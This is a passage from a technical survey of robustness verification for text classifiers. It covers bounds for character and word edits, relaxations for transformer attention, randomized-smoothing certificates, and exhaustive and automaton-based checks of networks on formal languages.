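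The formula also can underestimate the effect of insertions and deletions, although its limit is valid for replacements. An inserted character pushes every later character in its window along by one place, so the window can change at many places, while the formula allows for a change at only one. Suppose the embeddings are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, and a single filter 12 characters wide has weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. M(E) is 1 and M(K) is 12, so the formula limits the change in the filter's total output to 12 per edit. But in a long text of the form "ababab…", doubling one a in the middle changes the total by 15.

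For a network with one convolutional layer, like those in the experiments, multiplying M(K) by (q + 1)/2 is enough to make the limit valid. This factor is 5.5 for a ten-character window, though a more careful count could reduce it. The one-edit results are all at or below the exhaustive ones, so they show no sign of false certificates, but the two-edit results have no exhaustive results to compare with. Until someone corrects the constant, the 38.80 and 13.93 percent figures are certified accuracies for replacements only.

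LipsLev does not extend to transformers. Most transformers group characters into tokens, and changing one character can change several tokens. Standard self-attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are large.

### Why self-attention is hard to bound

Self-attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different words. For each word i, the network computes three vectors from the word's current representation: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

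bᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(bᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The score bᵢⱼ sets how strongly word i attends to word j, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The second line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output zᵢ is a weighted average of the value vectors.

If an attacker changes one word, that word's query, key and value all change. After the first layer, the change has reached every position, so every dot product multiplies two uncertain vectors. Such products also occur in the gates of an LSTM, but a transformer has far more of them. With four attention heads and 64 numbers per query, a 20-word sentence needs over 100,000 products per layer for the attention scores and as many again for the weighted averages.

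The softmax adds a division in which the numerator is also part of the denominator. Suppose word i attends to two words, the first with a score in [−1, 1] and the second with a score fixed at 0. The first word's attention weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator separately, it gets [0.37, 2.72] and [1.37, 3.72], so its bounds on the weight are [0.10, 1.99], even though an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

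### Relaxations for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers. It works backwards from the margin with linear bounds, as in the methods for recurrent networks. For a product xy with x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], one lower bound follows from the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) is never negative:

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y

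Starting from (uₓ − x)(u_y − y) gives a second one:

xy ≥ u_y x + uₓ y − uₓ u_y

Both bounds have the smallest average gap to the true product of any linear lower bound. The method uses one of them throughout.

DeepT, a verifier by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), carries zonotopes forwards instead. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT reduces the number of error terms to save time and requires the attention weights to add up to 1, which excludes impossible combinations like the one above. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list both verifiers among the methods for synonym substitution. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) replaces the linear bounds on the softmax with tighter ones and reports gains on a transformer trained on SST-2.

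Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They observe that any weighted average of the two lower bounds has the same average gap, so a verifier can tune the weights for each input, as PROVER does with its planes for LSTMs.

A small example shows how much this can help. Suppose x lies in [0, 2], y lies in [−1, 1], and the margin is xy − y + 1.2. Its true minimum is 0.2.

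| Lower bound on xy | Resulting lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| First bound: −x | −1.8 |
| Second bound: x + 2y − 2 | −1.8 |
| Equal mixture: y − 1 | 0.2 |

The mixture gives the exact answer, while neither bound alone gives a certificate.

In practice the gains were much smaller. Huang, Wei and their coauthors trained models with up to three attention layers, four heads and a hidden size of 256, the same set-up as Shi and colleagues. The attacker could move one word's vector within a ball. The table gives the average certified ℓ₂ radius over 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp reviews and 50 for SST.

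| Data | Layers | Bounds of Shi and colleagues | Adjustable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| SST | 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 |
| SST | 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| SST | 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 |

The average radius rose by 0.3 to 10 percent across all three distances they tried. In their introduction, they say they can verify 85 percent of the instances that existing methods cannot, but their experiments show only that the new bounds gave a larger radius in about 85 percent of the comparisons. One check on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older bounds, and each radius needed about 15 checks.

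The certified radii shrink as layers are added, but the experiment reports no attack, so it cannot show whether deeper networks are less robust or the bounds are looser. Huang, Wei and colleagues also tested changes to two words, but left out changes to more than three because the certified radii became too small to compare usefully. They did not try larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of verification methods and of their hardware. The smaller standard version of BERT, whose design these networks imitate, has 12 layers and a hidden size of 768.

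*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) again looks for the largest ε that a verifier can certify for an encoder, the part of a transformer that classifiers such as BERT use. It argues that such a radius can ease concern about synonym attacks, but this is true only for synonyms whose embeddings lie inside the ball.

*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) avoids the embedding problem by enumeration. It tests every single synonym substitution, then every combination of two, and so on, running many texts in parallel on a graphics processor. If no combination of up to *k* substitutions changes the prediction, *k* is a lower bound on the safe number, and the smallest attack found so far gives an upper bound. The program can stop at any time and return both bounds. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a transformer is no harder to certify than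 an LSTM, apart from the running time. But the number of texts to test grows quickly. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has almost 20 million variants with exactly four substitutions.

### Certifying a vote

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier into a smoothed classifier by hiding random parts of the text many times and taking a vote over the base classifier's answers. The certificate applies to this vote. The proof does not require knowledge of the network's weights or design, so it works for both an LSTM and a language model accessed through a paid interface.

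In the masking version, the program keeps s of the n words visible and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. Every choice of s positions is equally likely. Suppose an attacker changes d words. If all the changed words happen to be masked, the original and the changed text produce exactly the same masked copy, and the base classifier gives the same answer to both. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently. Their share is

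Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions from n. At worst, every one of these copies switches from the winning class to its rival. With two classes, the winner keeps its majority if its original share p satisfies p − Δ > 0.5. With more classes, its lead over the runner-up must exceed 2Δ, because each switched vote lowers one share and raises the other.

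If a text has 20 words and each copy leaves two visible, there are 190 ways to choose the two positions, and 171 of them leave out any given word. A single changed word is therefore visible in 19 of the 190 copies and can affect only 10 percent of the votes, so a prediction with more than 60 percent of the vote is certified against that change.

| Changed words | Share of copies showing at least one | Share of votes needed |
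|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 0.521 | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify six changed words, since more than half of the copies would show at least one of them. Leaving more words visible makes the base classifier more accurate but lowers the maximum number of changes that can be certified. With ten of the 20 words visible, a single changed word appears in half the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify one change.

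A program could classify all 190 possible copies and know the exact vote, which would make the certificate deterministic. A review of 230 words with 23 visible has too many possible copies for that, so the program classifies a random sample. It then computes a lower confidence limit for the winner's true share of the vote, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for yes-or-no samples.

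Suppose 800 of 1,000 sampled copies vote "positive". The estimate of 0.8 is above the 0.784 needed to certify three changes, but its lower 95 percent confidence limit is about 0.778, so the program can certify only two. If 3,200 of 4,000 copies vote "positive", the limit rises to about 0.789 and the program can certify three. More samples reduce the statistical error but cannot raise the ceiling in the table.

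The confidence level applies to each text separately. At 95 percent confidence, a set of 1,000 certificates could in the worst case contain around 50 false ones, although there should be far fewer when most votes are well above the threshold. The proof also concerns the exact vote, while a deployed system estimates the vote from a sample each time it makes a prediction, so a changed text whose true vote is close to even could get the wrong label by chance.

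### From synonyms to insertions and deletions

The first smoothing methods for text covered only word substitutions, so their certificates don't hold if an attacker inserts even one word. SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), classifies copies of a text with random synonym replacements and takes a majority vote, so it needs a list of the synonyms an attacker might use. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, masks words instead and needs no list, because its certificate lets the attacker replace a word with any other.

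Text-CRS, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), aims to cover insertions, deletions and reordering using limits on how far the word vectors and their positions move. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) show in *CERT-ED* that these limits are too small to cover even one arbitrary deletion. Deleting the first of n words moves every other word one place forward and the empty slot to the end, a total of 2(n − 1) places. The Text-CRS certificate can cover at most n places, so it cannot cover this deletion in a text of more than two words.

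CERT-ED extends RS-Del, a 2023 method for detecting malware. It deletes each word independently with probability p and closes the gaps. The argument is the same as for masking. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear with probability pʳ, and the two texts then leave the same remainder. Insertions and deletions need a slightly longer proof, because they change the number of words. For any mixture of r edits, the certified radius is

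r = log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p, rounded down,

where μ₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share and μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. With p = 0.9, a unanimous vote gives r = 6.

The base classifier was RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer similar in design to BERT, and was fine-tuned on texts with randomly deleted words. The table shows results with 90 percent of the words deleted.

| Data | RoBERTa alone | Vote | Median certified edits |
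|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 |

On spam and LUN, the median text reaches the maximum of six edits, so a tenth of the words is nearly always enough to identify the class. The vote is less decisive for film reviews, perhaps because a review's verdict can depend on a few words.

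Smoothing should therefore do badly on many synthetic tasks. IBP certified every test sequence in the first-and-last-word task of Jia and colleagues. If smoothing kept each word with probability 0.1, only 1 percent of the copies would contain both decisive words, and the vote would be close to even. The ranking of verification methods on such sequences could be the reverse of their ranking on spam.

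The certified radii are small compared with the changes attackers make. On IMDB, the CERT-ED vote classified 87.9 percent of 1,000 sampled reviews correctly, but only 54.0 percent under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones and is not limited to two edits. RoBERTa alone fell to 8.0 percent under the attack, so the vote helped well beyond its certified range, though without a formal guarantee.

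A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate rise with text length. On IMDB, their main setting deletes at least 90 percent of the words. In longer reviews it keeps about 23 words on average, so a 460-word review loses 95 percent. The proof is harder because an insertion or deletion also changes the rate. They handle this by computing, for every mix of edits, the worst vote consistent with the observed one. The average certified radius on IMDB rose from 2.35 to 2.86 edits, with almost the same accuracy.

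An extended version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that the number of texts inside the median certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A gain of 30 orders amounts to only four or five more edits. Replacing one word of a 230-word text with any word from a 50,000-word vocabulary gives over ten million texts, so each extra edit adds about seven orders of magnitude.

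The comparison also fixes CERT-ED's deletion rate at 90 percent, while AdaptDel+ can choose a higher one. On SpamAssassin, the median region contains about 10³⁹ texts for CERT-ED at 90 percent and 10⁷³ for AdaptDel+. But CERT-ED at 95 percent reaches 10⁶⁷ with slightly higher accuracy (97.8 against 96.9 percent). Most of the improvement on this dataset thus comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can also do.

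### Large language models as classifiers

Smoothing a large language model takes a lot of computation because every vote requires a call to the model. A text that is 90 percent mask symbols also looks nothing like the model's training data. SelfDenoise (Ji et al., 2024) uses the model to fill in the masked words before classifying the text, which roughly doubles the computation.

*CluCERT*, presented at AAAI in 2026, replaces that step with cheaper ones:

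1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The program masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with similar words, mainly from the dictionary WordNet.
3. It turns each of the resulting copies into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters and discards all copies outside the largest cluster.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program computes a certified radius from the vote.

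The certification experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, an old model, with 2,000 examples per dataset and 1,000 copies of each example. The table shows the average number of word changes certified. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the "class" is the numerical answer.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
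| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. However, its radii are not certificates in the sense of the masking proof.

The most serious problem concerns how CluCERT fills the gaps left by masked words. The masking proof works because the original and the changed text produce identical copies once the changed word is masked. CluCERT's published proof assumes this too, but CluCERT replaces each masked word with a synonym of that word, so the copies can differ. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", a copy of the original might contain "considerate" where a copy of the changed text contains "courteous", and the classifier may treat the two copies differently.

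A second gap comes from a factor γ that multiplies Δ in the bound. Setting γ to 1 gives the strict condition. CluCERT instead sets γ to roughly the winner's share of the vote, on the assumption that copies showing the changed words vote like all the others. An attacker would choose words for which this is false. In the 20-word example, if 75 percent of the copies vote "positive" and the attacker changes three words, the strict bound leaves 0.75 − 0.284 = 0.466, which is not a majority. With γ = 0.75, the bound leaves 0.537, and the program issues a certificate. If every copy that showed those three words had voted "positive", changing them could bring the true vote down to 0.466, and the certificate would be false.

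The other steps weaken the guarantee further. The radius applies to the shortened text, but an edit to the full text can change which words the language model keeps. An edit can also change which cluster is largest, and the proof that clustering enlarges the radius assumes without proof that clustering shifts votes towards the winning class. CluCERT's figures are better read as estimates of stability under random rewording. Its other experiments, with the open model Vicuna, provide the same kind of evidence through lower attack success rates. On SST-2, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3 percent of texts with CluCERT and 52.3 percent with RanMASK.

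### Comparing the guarantees

A certified radius of 2 can mean quite different things depending on the method. The table lists what each one covers.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Classifier it applies to | Edits covered | Largest model mentioned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | Deterministic | The network, after constrained training | Character replacements; insertions and deletions need a larger constant | One-layer CNN |
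| Linear relaxations | Deterministic | The network itself | Any movement of one or two word vectors within a ball | Three-layer transformer |
| TextVerifier | Deterministic | The network itself | A limited number of listed synonyms | Any model that is fast enough |
| CERT-ED and AdaptDel | Probabilistic | The vote | Any word insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius | RoBERTa |
| CluCERT | Estimate | The vote on a shortened text | Word replacements | ChatGPT-3.5 |

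The certificate covers only the vote over many runs of the base classifier, so someone who runs RoBERTa once per text to save time gets no guarantee. In the CERT-ED experiments, each prediction took 1,000 runs and certifying its radius took another 4,000, for a total of about 3.3 seconds per IMDB review.

Smoothing also certifies robustness to edits that a classifier should not ignore. Within the certified radius, any word can replace any other, so "wonderful" can become "terrible". Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can decide a text's sentiment, so the correct label may change within the radius. A classifier with a large radius on short reviews would therefore misclassify some altered reviews. This matters less for spam and long news articles, because changing two or three words seldom changes their category. Whether a given radius is desirable therefore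 depends on the dataset, and for a synthetic task it depends on the rule that generates the data.

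## What has been shown on synthetic data?

The rule that generates a synthetic dataset determines how much a robustness test on it can prove. When the rule is exact, researchers have checked networks by brute force and proved some correct. They have seldom used such data to test bound propagation.

### Kinds of synthetic data

A formal grammar is an exact rule for which strings of symbols belong to a set, called a language. The parity language, for example, is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A program can apply the rule to any string, so it can compute the true label after any edit, which is impossible for natural text. It can therefore also determine when a classifier should change its answer. In parity, replacing any one symbol with the other flips the true label. If a network labels a string correctly, a proof that no single replacement changes its answer would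 also prove that it mislabels every string produced by such a replacement.

Templates produce sentences by filling slots, as in "The [dish] was [adjective]". Part of the R-U-A-Robot dataset, which collects ways to ask whether one is talking to a machine, comes from such a generator. The label is certain if an edit swaps one permitted filler for another, but not if the edit goes outside the template. Machine-generated paraphrases read more like natural text, but no rule guarantees that they keep the label, so researchers have to assume they do or ask people to check.

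Researchers test many verifiers for recurrent networks on sequences that are not text, such as the pen strokes and image rows of digits that Lin and Hong used. People wrote most of those digits, so the data are synthetic only in that they stand in for text. Unlike a pen stroke, which is still a pen stroke after a slight shift, a slightly shifted word vector usually matches no word.

### Checking every neighbour of a string

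Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, tested recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, seven rules for strings of 0s and 1s. A deterministic finite automaton can apply each rule. It has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a table, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The automaton served as the oracle, the source of correct labels for edited strings.

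One measure of how hard a grammar is uses the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions or replacements that turn a string into one with the opposite label. This number is averaged separately over all accepted strings and all rejected strings of a given length, and the measure is the mean of the two averages.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | Average edit distance, length 8 | Average edit distance, length 14 |
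|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3 | Every odd run of 1s is followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | No "000" anywhere | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 1.17 | 1.75 |

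Wang and colleagues expected networks to have more trouble learning a grammar robustly when this distance is small. But the distance is an average over two classes that can differ greatly. Grammar 1 accepts only one string of length 8, "11111111", which a single edit turns into a rejected string. The 255 rejected strings contain 4.02 zeros on average, so they need about four edits to be accepted, and the mean for the two classes is 2.51. As strings get longer, the average distance grows only for the rejected ones.

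They ran the robustness test only on grammars 3, 4 and 7, because in the other four almost every edit to an accepted string changes its true label, which leaves almost nothing to check. For each grammar, they drew 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings of length 200 and repeated this 30 times. They kept only strings that the network already classified correctly. For each string, the program listed every string within one edit, used the automaton to discard those whose true label had changed, and ran the network on the rest. If the network misclassified any of these, the original string counted as not robust.

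This is feasible because a binary string of length 200 has at most 602 neighbours, so the program can run the network on all of them. There are 200 possible replacements and at most 200 distinct results of a deletion. Either symbol can be inserted in any of 201 places, but many insertions give the same string, so only 202 results are distinct. The result is exact for each sampled string, but it involves no bound propagation and so doesn't show how loose a verifier's bounds would be. It also covers only a tiny sample of the roughly 10⁶⁰ binary strings of that length.

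The networks had learned the short training strings well, and most remained robust on the long ones. With five network designs, three grammars and two classes, there were 30 results, and 25 of them were 100 percent. Four others were between 96 and 99 percent. The exception was the Elman network, the simple recurrent design without gates, which was robust on only about 4 percent of the accepted strings of grammar 3. (The printed formula divides by the string length instead of the number of strings. With 100 strings of length 200, it could never give a value below 50 percent, so the actual calculation must have been different.)

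Wang and colleagues attribute the Elman network's failure to poor generalisation to long strings. That is plausible, but the network could have scored 4 percent and still classified most long strings correctly. If 100 neighbours of each string keep their label and the network misclassifies each one independently with a probability of 3.2 percent, only about 4 percent of strings will have no misclassified neighbour. Wang and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy at length 200, so the cause could be a general decline on long strings or a particular weakness to edits.

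The results also do not match the difficulty measure. Grammar 7 has the largest average distance of the three grammars, yet three of the five designs failed on some of its accepted strings, and none failed on grammar 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that grammar 7 has too few accepted strings for balanced training data.

### Learning an automaton while checking a property

If the true rule is unknown, researchers can extract an automaton from the network. Wang and colleagues did this by grouping the network's hidden states into clusters, treating each cluster as a state, and recording which symbol led from one cluster to another. For one network design, this recovered the correct automaton in 50 percent of attempts on grammar 3 and in all attempts on grammar 1. However, an extracted automaton describes what the network does, so if it copies the network's mistakes, comparing the two will not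 reveal them. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to very large alphabets, which a vocabulary of words would require, but its comparison with earlier methods still uses the Tomita grammars.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of shared mistakes by supplying a separate specification. This is an automaton that accepts every string the network may label positive, and the task is to find out whether the network ever accepts a string outside it. Their method builds a second automaton, the hypothesis, to imitate the network:

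1. A classical learning algorithm called L* asks the network to label selected strings and builds a hypothesis from the answers.
2. A model checker, a program that compares automata exactly, looks for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If it finds one, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it as well, this is a real mistake and the search ends. If not, the hypothesis was wrong, and L* uses the string to improve it.
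4. If the hypothesis meets the specification, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts but the hypothesis rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If there is none, the verdict is "satisfied".

The method was tested on LSTMs trained to imitate 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols. The 138 specifications were made by turning some rejecting states of these automata into accepting ones. The method was compared with random testing and with a two-stage procedure that extracts a complete automaton before checking it. Each run had a limit of ten minutes.

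| Method | Mistakes found (of 138) | Average time | Average length of the mistake | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most mistakes, but property-directed search was more than four times as fast and found much shorter ones. Short mistakes are easier to interpret and sometimes reveal a pattern. In one case, the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the hypothesis had a loop for "abce". Repeating "abce" up to 100 times before the final "e" produced a mistake every time. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found repeating patterns like this for 81 of the 109 mistakes.

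An LSTM needed only 95 percent accuracy on its training strings to be included in the test, so these failure rates are not typical of well-trained networks.

Any mistake the program reports is certain, because the program has run the network on that string. A "satisfied" verdict is a statistical guarantee which, with the settings used, means that, with at least 99.95 percent confidence, a randomly drawn string has less than a 0.05 percent chance of being a mistake. This guarantee depends on how the program draws strings, so very long strings have little effect on it if the program rarely draws them. Unlike a certificate, it does not rule out a mistake one edit away from a particular string.

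Under the published formula, plain random testing must check about 16.6 million strings without finding a mistake to reach even this weaker verdict. If the average number of queries in the table covers all 138 runs, most of the 16 runs that found no mistake must have reached the time limit before checking that many.

The second test used real records of who met whom, and when, in places such as a hospital, a school and several workplaces. A contact sequence is a chain of people in which each meeting happens after the one before, so an infection could pass along it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated valid and broken chains of 5 to 15 people from seven such datasets and trained one network on each dataset. The networks averaged 99 percent accuracy on test chains. The specification required only that neighbours in the chain had met, regardless of when.

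All seven networks broke this rule. Property-directed search found a mistake in 0.41 seconds on average, while the two-stage procedure took almost 11 minutes. Random testing was about as fast as property-directed search, but the chains it found averaged 13 people, compared with two for property-directed search. A chain of two people is shorter than any in the training data. These mistakes show that the networks had not learned the rule for all lengths, but they are consistent with the 99 percent accuracy on chains of the trained lengths.

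### Strings longer than those in training

In both studies, networks failed on lengths outside their training range, though theory does not make this failure inevitable. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, report that even simple recurrent networks can in principle recognise every regular language, meaning every language that a finite automaton can recognise. LSTMs can also count, which is necessary for recognising some non-regular languages. These results do not establish whether training finds a solution that works at every length.

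In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained three neural network designs on 18 formal languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The table shows mean accuracy over ten training runs on five of the regular languages. "Balanced brackets" has two types of bracket, nested at most three deep.

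| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| "01" repeated | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| Balanced brackets | 70% | 95% | 91% |
| First symbol is 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Even Pairs | 99% | 60% | 83% |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On parity, the best LSTM reached 100 percent when longer strings were available for deciding when to stop training and which model to keep, while the best transformer reached only 60 percent.

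Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to certify an LSTM on all 1,000 test sequences of a synthetic task, each at most ten words long. The task uses almost the same rule as Even Pairs, in which the label depends only on whether the first and last symbols match. On much longer Even Pairs strings, the LSTMs of Butoi and colleagues averaged 83 percent accuracy without an attacker. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second group of LSTMs had ordinary training and the vocabularies differ. But complete certification on short sequences does not show that a network has learned the rule for longer ones.

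Butoi and colleagues also tested strings close to the boundary of a language. They made many of the invalid training strings by randomly editing valid ones, and confirmed the labels with an exact membership test. On the "01" and bracket languages, even the best transformer did worst on invalid strings that were one or two edits from a valid one. The best recurrent networks had almost perfect accuracy on both languages.

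The choice of training data can matter more than the amount. Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022), in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, trained LSTMs to recognise strings in which the number of zeros is a multiple of 3, 4 or 5. Accuracy was 100 percent on new strings from the same source but only 65 to 66 percent on a source with longer strings. When they also trained the LSTMs to predict the automaton's state after each symbol, accuracy on the longer strings rose to between 93 and 99 percent. In a similar experiment on parity, adding more examples did not raise accuracy above about 66 percent. Training on long strings carried over to short ones, but not the reverse.

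Random starting weights can also affect how well a model generalizes. In *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018) trained ten LSTMs that differed only in these weights. The training strings had equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. All ten models reached a similar training loss, but they made their first errors at different string lengths.

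Newer results are better, but networks can still fail at lengths beyond those a short test covers. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) covers rules for infinite sequences, such as "a request is always followed by a reply". Networks generalised almost perfectly on 92.6 percent of the tasks. On two tasks, accuracy was perfect on moderately longer sequences but fell towards 50 percent beyond lengths of about 300 and 345. The network in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) combines symbols in a tree instead of one after another. With a longer maximum training length, it reached 100 percent on 18 of 21 regular-language tasks and at least 99.9 percent on the others. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) argues that simple changes to training should usually be enough for recurrent models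 to generalise to longer sequences.

### Proofs about small transformers

An exact labeling rule also makes it possible to prove that a network classifies every input in some domain correctly. Its prediction then stays the same under any edit that keeps the input in that domain and preserves the true label.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers constrained so that a program can convert them into readable Python code. One task is to replace each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. A trained program gave perfect answers on its test sample, but a solver that searches for violations of the task's definition found that it answered "six" for a sequence of seven 4s. The program had counted correctly, but seven was not among its possible outputs because no training example had that answer.

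Lee and colleagues then ran another model with the same configuration on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet. It was wrong on 42 of them. A random sample of 1,000 of these sequences would miss all 42 about 88 percent of the time. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every sequence correctly. This proves correctness only for sequences of up to seven symbols. On two bracket-matching tasks, the selected baseline programs got 98.6 and 95.8 percent of complete outputs right, and deeper, six-layer versions still made errors on both.

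Running a network on every input soon takes too much computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs by working out how a network solves its task. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. One proof uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and infers a bound for the others. The sub-cubic proofs check even fewer combinations and assume the worst case for the rest. The table gives the accuracy each proof guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

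| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic proof without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

All four proofs concern the same networks, so the decline comes entirely from looser reasoning. As with interval bounds, a proof that does not track how the small errors from the network's unexplained parts relate to each other must assume that they all add up. Unlike a certificate, the result guarantees a minimum share of correct answers over all sequences without identifying which answers are correct.

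These proofs are still far from the scale of language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based work of this kind remains limited to small models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to convert text-generating transformers into automata that assign a weight to each string, but realistic vocabularies remain a barrier to using the method for verification. *Spec2Weights* (2026) instead has a language model write a network's weights directly from a plain-language specification. Proofs about such networks take little computation because the weights are small integers or short binary fractions.

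### Bound propagation on rule-made sequences

Few experiments have applied bound propagation to sequences with an exact labelling rule. Besides Jia and colleagues' first-and-last-word task, the main example is Xie and Alanwar's synthetic memory task, which tests whether Mamba and minGRU-type models can keep information over a long stretch and still be certified for every number of copies of a repeated passage.

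The remedies were the same as on film reviews: an added loss and a cap on how slowly the network forgets. On the memory task, only a cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the models had to remember, both preserved the certificates and kept memory within 5 points of ordinary certified training. This held in all three training runs of both models. On film reviews, where the label does not depend on the earlier context, the minGRU-type model kept most of its certificates with the added loss and a shorter cap of 512 tokens.

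## Do certified regions contain the sentences people write?

Bound propagation proves properties of regions of vectors, and most of the vectors in such a region are not the embedding of any text. The verifier still has to cover these vectors, and a single misclassified one can block a certificate even if every real sentence in the region is classified correctly. A region can also leave out a paraphrase that somebody might write, in which case the certificate doesn't cover it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and propose ways to measure it.

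They also use the term for a third problem, in which a sentence with a different meaning ends up inside the region. In one of their examples, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If a verifier has certified a region containing both sentences, the classifier is guaranteed to give both the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

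### From a sentence to a verified box

The verifiers in the earlier sections mostly work with one vector per word or character. Casadio and colleagues use one vector for the whole sentence, so a variant can be longer or shorter than the original. Their tool, ANTONIO, sets up the verification problems in stages:

1. A program makes variants of each sentence in the class of interest. It adds typos, deletes or repeats words, changes verb forms, or asks a language model to rephrase the sentence.
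2. A sentence encoder, which is a pre-trained transformer, turns the original and its variants into vectors. The first experiments use Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million parameters, and vectors of 30 numbers.
3. ANTONIO draws a region around these vectors.
4. A small network with 128 hidden ReLU units learns to classify the vectors, with or without extra training on the regions.
5. A verifier tries to prove that the small network assigns every vector in a region to the right class.

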